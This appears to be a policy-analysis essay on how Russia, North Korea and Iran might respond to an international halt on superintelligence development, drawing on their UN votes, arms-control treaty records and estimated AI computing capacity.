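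A halt would restrict computing power, as American export controls do. Russia could therefore make almost the same complaint about a halt that it makes about those controls, and other governments that resent the controls might agree. The founders could answer that a halt, unlike export controls, would bind them too.

Alimov never named China among the countries he criticized, although it has much of the capacity that alarmed him. Russia would probably object less strongly to a halt if both China and the United States proposed it.

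He also said in Shanghai that cooperation on AI was necessary because no state could develop and deploy the technology entirely alone (RIA Novosti's *Развитие ИИ касается интересов всех стран, заявил замглавы МИД* (2026)). This is in some tension with Putin's demand for independence. Russia seems to want other countries' knowledge and equipment without accepting their conditions, as most states would.

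In October Alimov commented on superintelligence only to object to the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" as a name for ordinary AI. He called the new name a departure from the principle that humans should keep control over significant decisions, and linked it to an American strategy of technological dominance (Sputnik, *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He said Russia's own approach rested on the UN Charter, sovereign equality, non-interference and developers' compliance with national laws (Belkin, *В МИД РФ отреагировали на решение Трампа дать ИИ новое название*, 2026).

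Alimov's appeal to human control resembles the case for a halt, and Russian diplomats could reuse it if Moscow ever wanted to sign a ban. But he was criticising a word, and he did not discuss what governments should do about AI that outmatches people at everything. Moscow might resist a treaty just because its title used Trump's word.

### Dmitriev's genie

The bluntest Russian comment on slowing AI down came from Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and is Putin's envoy for economic cooperation with other countries. In September 2026, responding to a report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown, he wrote on X that the genie could not be put back in the bottle, according to RT's *Дмитриев назвал невозможным замедление развития ИИ* (2026).

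Dmitriev's post is weak evidence of Russian policy. He negotiates investment and has no formal responsibility for arms control or AI. He was replying to company executives, and no government had proposed anything. The post was also about whether a slowdown is possible, and someone could think it impossible but still want one. A Russian state media report, *Глава РФПИ высказался о возможности замедлить развитие ИИ* (Karymova, 2026), made the post sound more like a considered position by expanding the one sentence it quoted into a statement that forced attempts to slow progress were doomed to fail.

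However, Putin said something similar in an official speech ten weeks later, so Dmitriev's pessimism is probably common among top Russian officials. Leaders who think a halt is impossible will expect others to cheat and may see little point in complying. Proof that inspectors could catch cheating might change their minds, but a warning about the danger would not.

### Russia's own resolution

In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economics and development, approved a Russian draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57. North Korea co-sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua (Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026)). Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft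 in December.

Russia's draft covers only non-military AI. It affirms the UN's role in discussions of the subject and supports two UN initiatives on AI governance. None of the provisions described in the press would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Russia's deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without dictation from a handful of states and corporations. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he complained that Western resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development assistance. Russia seems to have mainly wanted to win wider access to AI, or at least to lead the countries that want it.

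Many of the 57 opponents did not object to international rules for AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, called the draft an attempt to influence a separate UN process before real discussion had begun. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies.

The draft also includes a commitment to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. North Korea endorsed this despite being one of the most repressive states in the world. If it were equally insincere in promising not to build superintelligence, the promise would be worth very little without inspections.

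### The UN dialogue and the Shanghai organisation

The General Assembly set up the two initiatives in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One is a scientific panel on AI, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. Alimov went to Geneva in July for the Dialogue. He said that Russia had supported creating it and that it gave every state a chance to be heard.

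The Dialogue can't impose anything on its participants, so Russia risks nothing by supporting it. The founders of a halt could still use it to explain the danger to governments that distrust private warnings from Washington.

A week after the Geneva meeting, Russia helped found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China had promoted. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed for Russia, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, predicted that WAICO would play a significant role in regulating AI (Sputnik Serbia's *Шангај окупио светске лидере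 у области вештачке интелигенције* (2026)).

Iran joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as a founding member two weeks later, according to Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is unclear whether North Korea is a member, because Xinhua names only a few of the original signatories and North Korea is not among those named.

WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no limits on training and no inspections, so membership is weak evidence of whether Russia or Iran would accept either. It does show that both are willing to join an AI body headquartered in China. If China helped to set up a halt, it could use WAICO to bring them in, perhaps by offering access to Chinese AI as a reward. The United States would have to accept such rewards for two governments that it sanctions.

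### Votes on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Votes on military AI are more informative, because all three governments want to use the technology. Since 2023 the General Assembly has passed yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The resolutions express concern and call for more talks, but don't ban anything. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

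| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | North Korea | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Abstained | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against | Against | Not against | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Not against | Against |

Russia voted against all three UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. North Korea had abstained before but voted no in 2024, when the only other states opposed were Russia and Belarus. Iran did not vote no that year. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 of the UN's 193 members in support of one such resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

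The United States supported the first two resolutions. A year later, under Trump, it joined Russia and North Korea in voting against the third, though the subject had changed little. A vote therefore shows a government's position at the time, which a different leader in Moscow, Pyongyang or Washington could reverse.

In 2025 the First Committee also passed a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. Russia and the United States both voted against it. Nuclear powers often vote against texts in which states without nuclear weapons tell them how to run their arsenals, and the two countries may have opposed this one for that reason rather than because they want to let machines launch missiles.

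Russian diplomats have argued that autonomous weapons should be discussed in separate UN-backed talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus and Russia can therefore block them. When those talks reached a decision point on 21 November 2026, the participants agreed to continue them for two more years. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to both Russia and the United States, and adds that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

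Russia resisted firm limits even in the Geneva talks, the forum it had asked for. Its complaint about the General Assembly therefore looks more like a way to delay than a real objection to the venue. Its conduct in Geneva is also a fair guide to how it might use a veto on MIRI's council.

### North Korea and Iran

Kim Jong Un's best-known remarks about AI concern weapons. In 2025 he watched tests of attack drones that used AI and told his officials to give unmanned weapons and AI top priority in modernising the armed forces. These remarks and North Korea's votes suggest that Pyongyang would resist limits on military AI. The remarks don't show what Kim thinks about superintelligence, which drones don't need. A ban that let North Korea keep simple AI in its drones would not affect most of what he asked for.

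North Korea's support for the Russian resolution may also have more to do with Russia than with AI. The two countries have been military allies since 2024, and North Korean troops have fought against Ukraine. North Korea could co-sponsor a harmless text to gain its ally's goodwill without giving anything up. If Russia joined a halt, North Korea would lose diplomatic cover for refusing, but it would still have its own objections to inspectors.

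Iran has been more explicit. In August 2024 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, told the cabinet of the new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, that Iran must master the deeper layers of AI and not just use other people's products. Otherwise, he warned, foreign powers would create an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Iran would need the new agency's permission to use AI in some fields and be shut out of others.

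Supporters of a halt often mention the IAEA as a model. Khamenei saw a similar agency for AI as a threat, and as a reason to develop the technology quickly before the rules arrived. He was talking about access to AI, not the danger that it might escape human control. Officials who share his view would take any proposal resembling nuclear inspections as confirmation of his warning. Since he spoke, Israel and the United States have bombed the Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA used to inspect, which can only have made the agency a less acceptable model to those officials.

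Iran still joined WAICO, so it does not reject every international body that deals with AI. It may have accepted WAICO because that body offers cooperation, while the agency Khamenei described would hand out permissions. The founders would have more success in Tehran if they could offer technology and protection along with a halt, and if China presented the offer.

Votes that involve Iran are particularly hard to interpret because of its relations with the United States. On the day of the Russian AI vote, the same committee approved a resolution on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3. EconoTimes reports that the United States could not support the resolution because it referred to meetings held in Tehran. If that was the reason, Iran has grounds to doubt that it would be treated fairly under an AI treaty.

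### Does Russia oppose limits, or other people's limits?

Russia's record is consistent with two main readings. Moscow may oppose any limit on what it can build, and complain about unfairness because that wins more sympathy than open opposition. Or it may accept limits in principle but reject rules written by Washington and Beijing. How Russia would respond to an offer from the founders depends on which reading is right.

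| Offer from the founders | If Russia opposes any limit | If Russia opposes other people's limits |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft as written | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same draft, with a vote on the council | Finds a new objection, or joins in order to obstruct | Negotiates seriously and may sign |
| A treaty negotiated at the UN | Praises the venue and weakens the text | Helps to write real limits |
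| Inspections that bind the United States and China equally | Refuses | Accepts some, away from military sites |

Most of Alimov's statements are very weak evidence for either reading, because a government of either kind would make them. Russia gives up nothing by complaining about concentration, sanctions and closed formats, and these complaints appeal to developing countries whose votes it wants.

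Russia's positions are more telling when it had an equal voice or wrote the text itself. In the Geneva weapons talks, where it could block anything, it opposed binding rules. In its own UN resolution, it could have proposed limits but instead proposed wider access and left the military out. Both fit the first reading better. Putin's remark to Carlson fits the second, but it is older, he made it in an interview, and it commits him to nothing until he decides that the threat is real.

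These examples are also a poor match for a superintelligence ban. Autonomous weapons are useful to Russia in Ukraine now, and nobody expects drones to wipe out humanity. A government could refuse to give up a weapon it is using and still agree not to build something that might destroy it. The United States was also opposed in Geneva, and neither country's opposition there proves that it would reject every limit on AI.

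Russia seems likely to resist limits on its military AI in any forum and to be more open to bargaining over other AI. That distinction would be hard to maintain under a halt, because the same chips can train a model for an army or a bank. Russia would almost certainly reject a draft like MIRI's at first, and under either reading we could learn little from that refusal.

The founders could learn more by offering Russia a vote on the council in exchange for a list of its large data centres and a trial visit to one civilian site. A government that only wanted equal treatment would have a reason to accept. If Russia accepted the vote but kept postponing the visit, the founders would have better evidence of its intentions than they could get from a year of speeches.

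## How have they behaved under arms-control treaties?

Russia, North Korea and Iran have all broken arms-control agreements in different ways, though Russia and Iran also kept some for years. Their records are better evidence than their speeches of how they would behave under a halt, because a state gives something up whether it keeps a treaty or breaks it. Much of the evidence comes from the US government, a rival of all three, but international inspectors, defectors and a Russian president have confirmed some of its main findings.

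### Russia

Moscow's worst known violation was of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or keep biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty. By the time it took effect in 1975, Soviet leaders were building up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of a biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

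In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could check. Western governments learned the real scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The U.S. State Department (2025) judges in its yearly report on treaty compliance that Russia took over the programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive one, which Russia denies.

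Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had given up their biological weapons. They were wrong, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so they had no way to find out. Its members were still discussing how to verify compliance in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

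Russia broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty more gradually. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to US intelligence, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade.

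Russia exploited an exception in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that let a state test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. It fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation and complained about American launchers in Romania. A laboratory could try to evade a superintelligence ban in a similar way, by splitting a large project into training runs that each stay below the monitoring threshold.

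Russia destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared but apparently kept a small undeclared amount. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of the declared 39,967 tonnes, which ended in September 2017. Five months later, according to British investigators, Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny nearly died from a similar poison. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* quotes the State Department's conclusion that Russia "retains an undeclared chemical weapons program".

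The inspectors were right about the declared stockpile, but it was old and expensive to guard. A few grams of nerve agent, by contrast, are easy to hide and useful to an intelligence service. Under a halt, a government could similarly open its big data centres to inspectors while keeping one cluster secret.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended without proof that either side had secretly exceeded its limits by much, if at all. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The State Department objected that it could no longer verify this, according to Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*. Washington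 retaliated by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) describes the treaty's last months. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that an American official denied any informal deal existed. Putin's offer covered the limits but not the inspections, so Washington would have had to rely on satellites and spies to check Russia's compliance.

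For decades before that, Moscow mostly kept to the nuclear limits that Washington could check. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both met those limits by the end of 2001. One exception was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, spotted by American satellites in 1983, that broke a treaty on missile defence. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

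The Soviet Union also helped design the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to prevent West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let it keep its own, whereas a superintelligence ban would not exempt Russia.

Russia might value a halt more if it had a role in running it. MIRI's main draft treaty starts with a council of two, but a separate version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, might suit Russia better. This version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of fifteen, with a seat for each permanent member of the UN Security Council. Russia would get the status it wants but no veto, because the council would approve challenge inspections by majority vote.

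Russia is more likely to join a superintelligence ban and cheat than to refuse forever. It would probably respect limits on large, visible computing facilities if the United States and China accepted the same limits. It would be least trustworthy about anything small enough to hide. Inspections might end the next time it has a serious quarrel with Washington.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. It put off admitting IAEA inspectors until 1992, then told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. The mix of isotopes in the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the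 treaty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect, and negotiated with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led group would supply fuel oil and build two power reactors of a kind less suited to making weapons.

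The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, but neither side fully met its commitments. Oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in 2002, a year before the first was meant to be finished. North Korea secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

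The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already given the rest in 1993. MIRI's draft would require twelve months' notice, but a state that expelled inspectors at the start could work unobserved for most of that year unless the signatories acted quickly.

The State Department finds that North Korea was already violating the NPT when it left. It has also broken later promises, including one in 2005 to abandon its nuclear weapons. North Korea used to hide its uranium enrichment, but by January 2025 Kim Jong Un had toured two enrichment plants in front of state media.

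North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. According to the State Department, it has run an offensive biological programme throughout its membership, and the only report it sent to other members, in 1990, declared nothing. This is what we would expect from a government that objects more to being inspected than to making commitments, though two treaties are too few to establish a pattern.

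North Korea would therefore probably refuse a strict halt, or sign in return for payment and hide what it could. The Agreed Framework suggests that paying could still be worthwhile, since it stopped plutonium production at a known site for eight years, although it didn't stop secret work elsewhere. The ban's founders could offer a similar deal for North Korea's known computing centres, while acknowledging that it wouldn't cover the rest of the country.

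A halt might also conflict with North Korea's alliance with Russia. In their 2024 partnership treaty, the two countries promise to cooperate and do joint research in several fields, including AI. If Russia signed a halt and North Korea did not, the other signatories would need to know what Russian scientists were sharing with North Korea.

### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and has never left. It hid important nuclear work for nearly two decades, until an exile group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Western leaders exposed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, but Iran has always said its nuclear work is peaceful.

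In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found man-made uranium particles, traces of the old work, at three sites that Iran had never declared. According to the State Department, Iran had still not adequately explained the particles at two of the sites by the end of 2024. Iran denied having done any nuclear work there that it should have declared.

Iran's best record came under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Russia, China and three European countries. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, to keep only a small stockpile and to accept much closer inspection. In return, the other countries lifted many sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was staying within the deal's main limits. Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions.

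Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. It then broke them openly, one step at a time. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, close to the 90 percent used in weapons, and withdrew some of the inspectors' extra access. Its stockpile of this uranium grew from 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 441 kilograms by June 2025. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

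On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack again. The Associated Press reported that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Iran still promised to resume full cooperation when conditions allowed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026)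 reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may sincerely fear that inspections would help an attacker, but it would also have reason to refuse them if it had something to hide.

Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November 2026. It had reaffirmed the treaty in a June memorandum with the United States, but that agreement later broke down (Vesti, *В Иране заявили, что не выходили из договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*, 2026). In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that any decision to leave would depend on US behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a serious national demand in Iran*, 2026). On 23 November the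 head of parliament's national security committee said that members had registered several bills to leave and could act quickly once the leadership agreed (RIA Novosti).

Iran has threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before without doing so. In late 2024 an Iranian official said the country might leave if European governments brought back UN sanctions. They did so in September 2025, and Iran stayed. Membership gives Iran a legal claim to civilian nuclear technology, and it can use the threat of leaving as leverage. The wars may have changed how Iran weighs these benefits, but leaving would give its enemies an argument for attacking again.

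Iran would probably sign a halt if the terms were good, then work close to its limits. For example, it might keep many separate clusters just under 16 H100-equivalents so that it could combine them later. If the founders broke their commitments, Iran would probably exceed the limits step by step and use each step to bargain.

### Why did some agreements hold?

The table compares five agreements by whether others could check compliance, whether the other side kept its word, and what followed a violation.

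| Agreement | Could others check? | Did the other side keep its word? | What followed a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (Soviet Union) | No inspections | Yes, though Moscow doubted it | Years of denial and little punishment |
| INF Treaty (Russia) | Inspections until 2001 | Yes, though Russia disputes it | The United States left after five years of public complaints |
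| New START (Russia) | Inspections until 2020 | Yes, until Russia broke the rules on inspections | The United States withheld its own data |
| Agreed Framework (North Korea) | Only at known sites | Partly, with long delays | The deal collapsed and North Korea left the NPT |
| 2015 nuclear deal (Iran) | Yes, with wide access | No, the United States withdrew | More sanctions, then war |

States complied more when inspectors were present, but inspections may not be the only reason. A government that plans to cheat has a reason to reject inspections, so treaties with inspections may have had more honest signatories. The Soviet Union, for instance, refused nearly all on-site inspection until the mid-1980s. We also know only about the cheating that someone discovered. Both problems make inspections look more effective than they are.

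Motive also affected compliance. Russia kept thousands of warheads under START, so it could comply without weakening its deterrent. North Korea wanted a bomb to protect its government after it lost Soviet support, and the fuel oil it was offered instead gave little protection. A halt to superintelligence development would be closer to START in this respect, since it would leave existing weapons in place. However, a leader who saw superintelligence as the only way to survive would have as strong a motive to cheat as North Korea had.

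The founders of a halt would probably offer Iran sanctions relief or access to AI. Iran would have reason to distrust the offer, because an American president abandoned the last such deal in 2018 while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. Rewards from China would depend less on American elections. The founders could also deliver rewards in stages, so that neither side had to trust the other with everything at once.

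Detection seldom stopped a violation quickly. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test fourteen years after doubts first arose about its plutonium, despite diplomacy, sanctions and a partial freeze. Russia had its 9M729 missile in service before the United States left the INF Treaty. Fourteen years would be far too long if a capable violator of a superintelligence ban were only a couple of years behind the leaders, as Scher and colleagues estimate for the next developer after the United States and China.

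### What Libya and Ukraine taught

According to Arms Control Today, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, promised in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and US officials then helped to carry out the pledge. In 2011 a NATO-led air campaign helped rebels overthrow him, and they killed him. Within days of the first airstrikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the earlier deal as a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Khamenei mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West.

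Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to give them up. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not fight.

Neither Libya's case nor Ukraine's proves that disarmament caused the attack. Libya never had a nuclear weapon, and NATO intervened because of an uprising that nobody had expected when Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003. Ukraine had warheads on its soil, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. South Africa, Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up nuclear weapons, and nobody invaded them afterwards. But leaders who fear for their lives will give more weight to Gaddafi's death than to those three examples. Since June 2025 they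 have also seen the United States and Israel bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, but not North Korea, which has dozens.

The lesson gives North Korea a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A halt to superintelligence development would let it keep them, since it would only have to renounce a technology it has never had. The halt's founders should therefore not combine it with any demand that North Korea disarm, because that would make refusal almost certain.

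The lesson is a bigger problem in Iran, where some officials may already regret stopping short of a bomb. They could see a ban on superintelligence as a request to give up a second chance. A written promise not to attack Iran might not reassure them, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite having made a similar one. But Iran also learned that getting close to a decisive weapon without having one is dangerous. A superintelligence project could put Iran back in that position for years, with no guarantee of producing a usable weapon.

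### How well do these cases fit AI?

The violators wanted weapons they could use or threaten to use. Perhaps nobody could use a superintelligence that way, but the Soviet biological programme suggests that this might not deter cheating. Soviet scientists prepared smallpox as a weapon even though the disease could have spread back to their own country. They thought vaccines and careful planning would protect them, and a leader could be just as confident about controlling an AI.

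The standard of success would also be different for a superintelligence ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* notes that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. That is a good result by most measures, but if MIRI is right about the danger, even one such failure of a superintelligence ban would be a disaster.

AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear material in one important way, because neither Iran nor North Korea can make advanced ones. Both countries mine their own uranium, which is fairly common, and build their own centrifuges.

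Counting the chips that already exist would be harder. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* gives each member 120 days to find and list all its large clusters, and some lists would be wrong by accident. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003, apparently because officials had lost track of it. If inspectors found an unlisted cluster in Russia, Russia would call it a mistake, and the inspectors would have to decide whether it was one.

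Software also leaves less evidence than nuclear work. The plutonium samples revealed that North Korea's declaration was false, and uranium particles remained at Iranian sites more than fifteen years after the suspected activity. A state that trains a forbidden model can copy it to a few disks and erase the records. The chips would remain, but they would look the same as chips used for permitted work such as weather forecasting.

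Biology is a closer comparison for research on algorithms than nuclear physics is. The State Department admits that it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids. The same problem would arise under a halt if a paper made medical AI more efficient but could also make a more general system cheaper to train.

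A halt would limit both large computing clusters and research. The limits on clusters resemble START, under which inspectors counted large, expensive objects and Moscow mostly complied. The limits on research resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow broke for decades. The founders could therefore trust Russia's promises about data centres more than its promises about research.

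## How much computing power do they have, and how could they get more?

Russia, North Korea and Iran could train AI during a halt only with chips they already had or could get, whatever they had promised. Together they probably hold less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power. Russia has most of that share, but Ukrainian drone strikes took its best-known machines out of service in October 2026. North Korea and Iran disclose so little that any figure for them is partly a guess.

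Small additions of computing power would matter a great deal to all three countries. A shipment of chips too small to noticeably change the American or Chinese total could double Russia's, and a few crates could double North Korea's.

### The American and Chinese totals

In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's known clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI), and China had 15 percent. But those figures covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI no longer recommends the dataset behind them.

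Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The drop from the earlier estimate of 15 percent for China may only reflect the change of method.

An April entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents at roughly 5 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. On that basis, the United States had about 14 million and China about 2 million.

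Both figures are already too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If sales have kept doubling at that rate, the world total has probably passed 40 million H100-equivalents.

### Russia's known machines

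Russian companies built their AI on American hardware. Before 2022, a company that could afford 10,000 Nvidia chips had no trouble getting them delivered and installed, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). Sberbank linked its first large AI supercomputer to Microsoft's cloud so it could rent extra capacity. Russia never seriously tried to develop competitive AI chips of its own.

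Russia could not quickly catch up in chipmaking now. Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026) reports that Russian factories can mass-produce only 90- to 180-nanometre chips. Smaller numbers indicate newer generations of manufacturing, and Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is a 7-nanometre chip. Russian chipmakers hope to reach 28 nanometres by 2030, according to To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Nvidia's best chips were at that level about ten years ago.

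The table lists Russia's best-known AI machines. The chip counts for Yandex's three machines come from Yandex's *Supercomputers*, ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021). The count for Sberbank's newer machine comes from Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo*. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion of 2,048 A100s to about 650 H100-equivalents.

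| Machine | Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100s | About 500 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100s | About 350 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100s | About 350 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | More than 700 A100s | About 220 |
| Christofari | Sberbank | About 1,200 V100s | About 75 |
| MSU-270 | Moscow State University | About 100, make undisclosed | About 100 |

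The figure for MSU-270 is the least certain. The advertised speed reported in Shilov's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* works out at about 4 petaflops per chip. Nvidia advertises roughly that speed for an H100 under the most favourable assumptions, so the table counts each chip as one H100.

These six machines add up to about 1,600 H100-equivalents. Chervonenkis alone is more than thirty times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. But in the third quarter, Broadcom shipped as much computing power as all six machines combined every two hours, on average.

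### What the public lists leave out

Russia certainly has more chips than this. Moscow State University has kept its newest supercomputer off the Top500, the standard international ranking, although it should have been near the top according to T-invariant's *Sunny Peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024). Katerina Tikhonova, widely reported to be Putin's daughter, heads the university's AI institute, whose four laboratories all do research with both civilian and military uses. Tikhonova has said that Russia follows trends in supercomputing rather than creating them, and named drones and the oil and gas industry as the main applications.

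Some newer chips have reached Russia despite sanctions. HSE University in Moscow openly lists Nvidia H100s and H200s in *HPC Cluster "cHARISMa"*. Nvidia started selling these chips only after the invasion of Ukraine, and the United States forbids anyone to sell them to Russia. The whole cluster has only 51 computing nodes, many of them with older chips.

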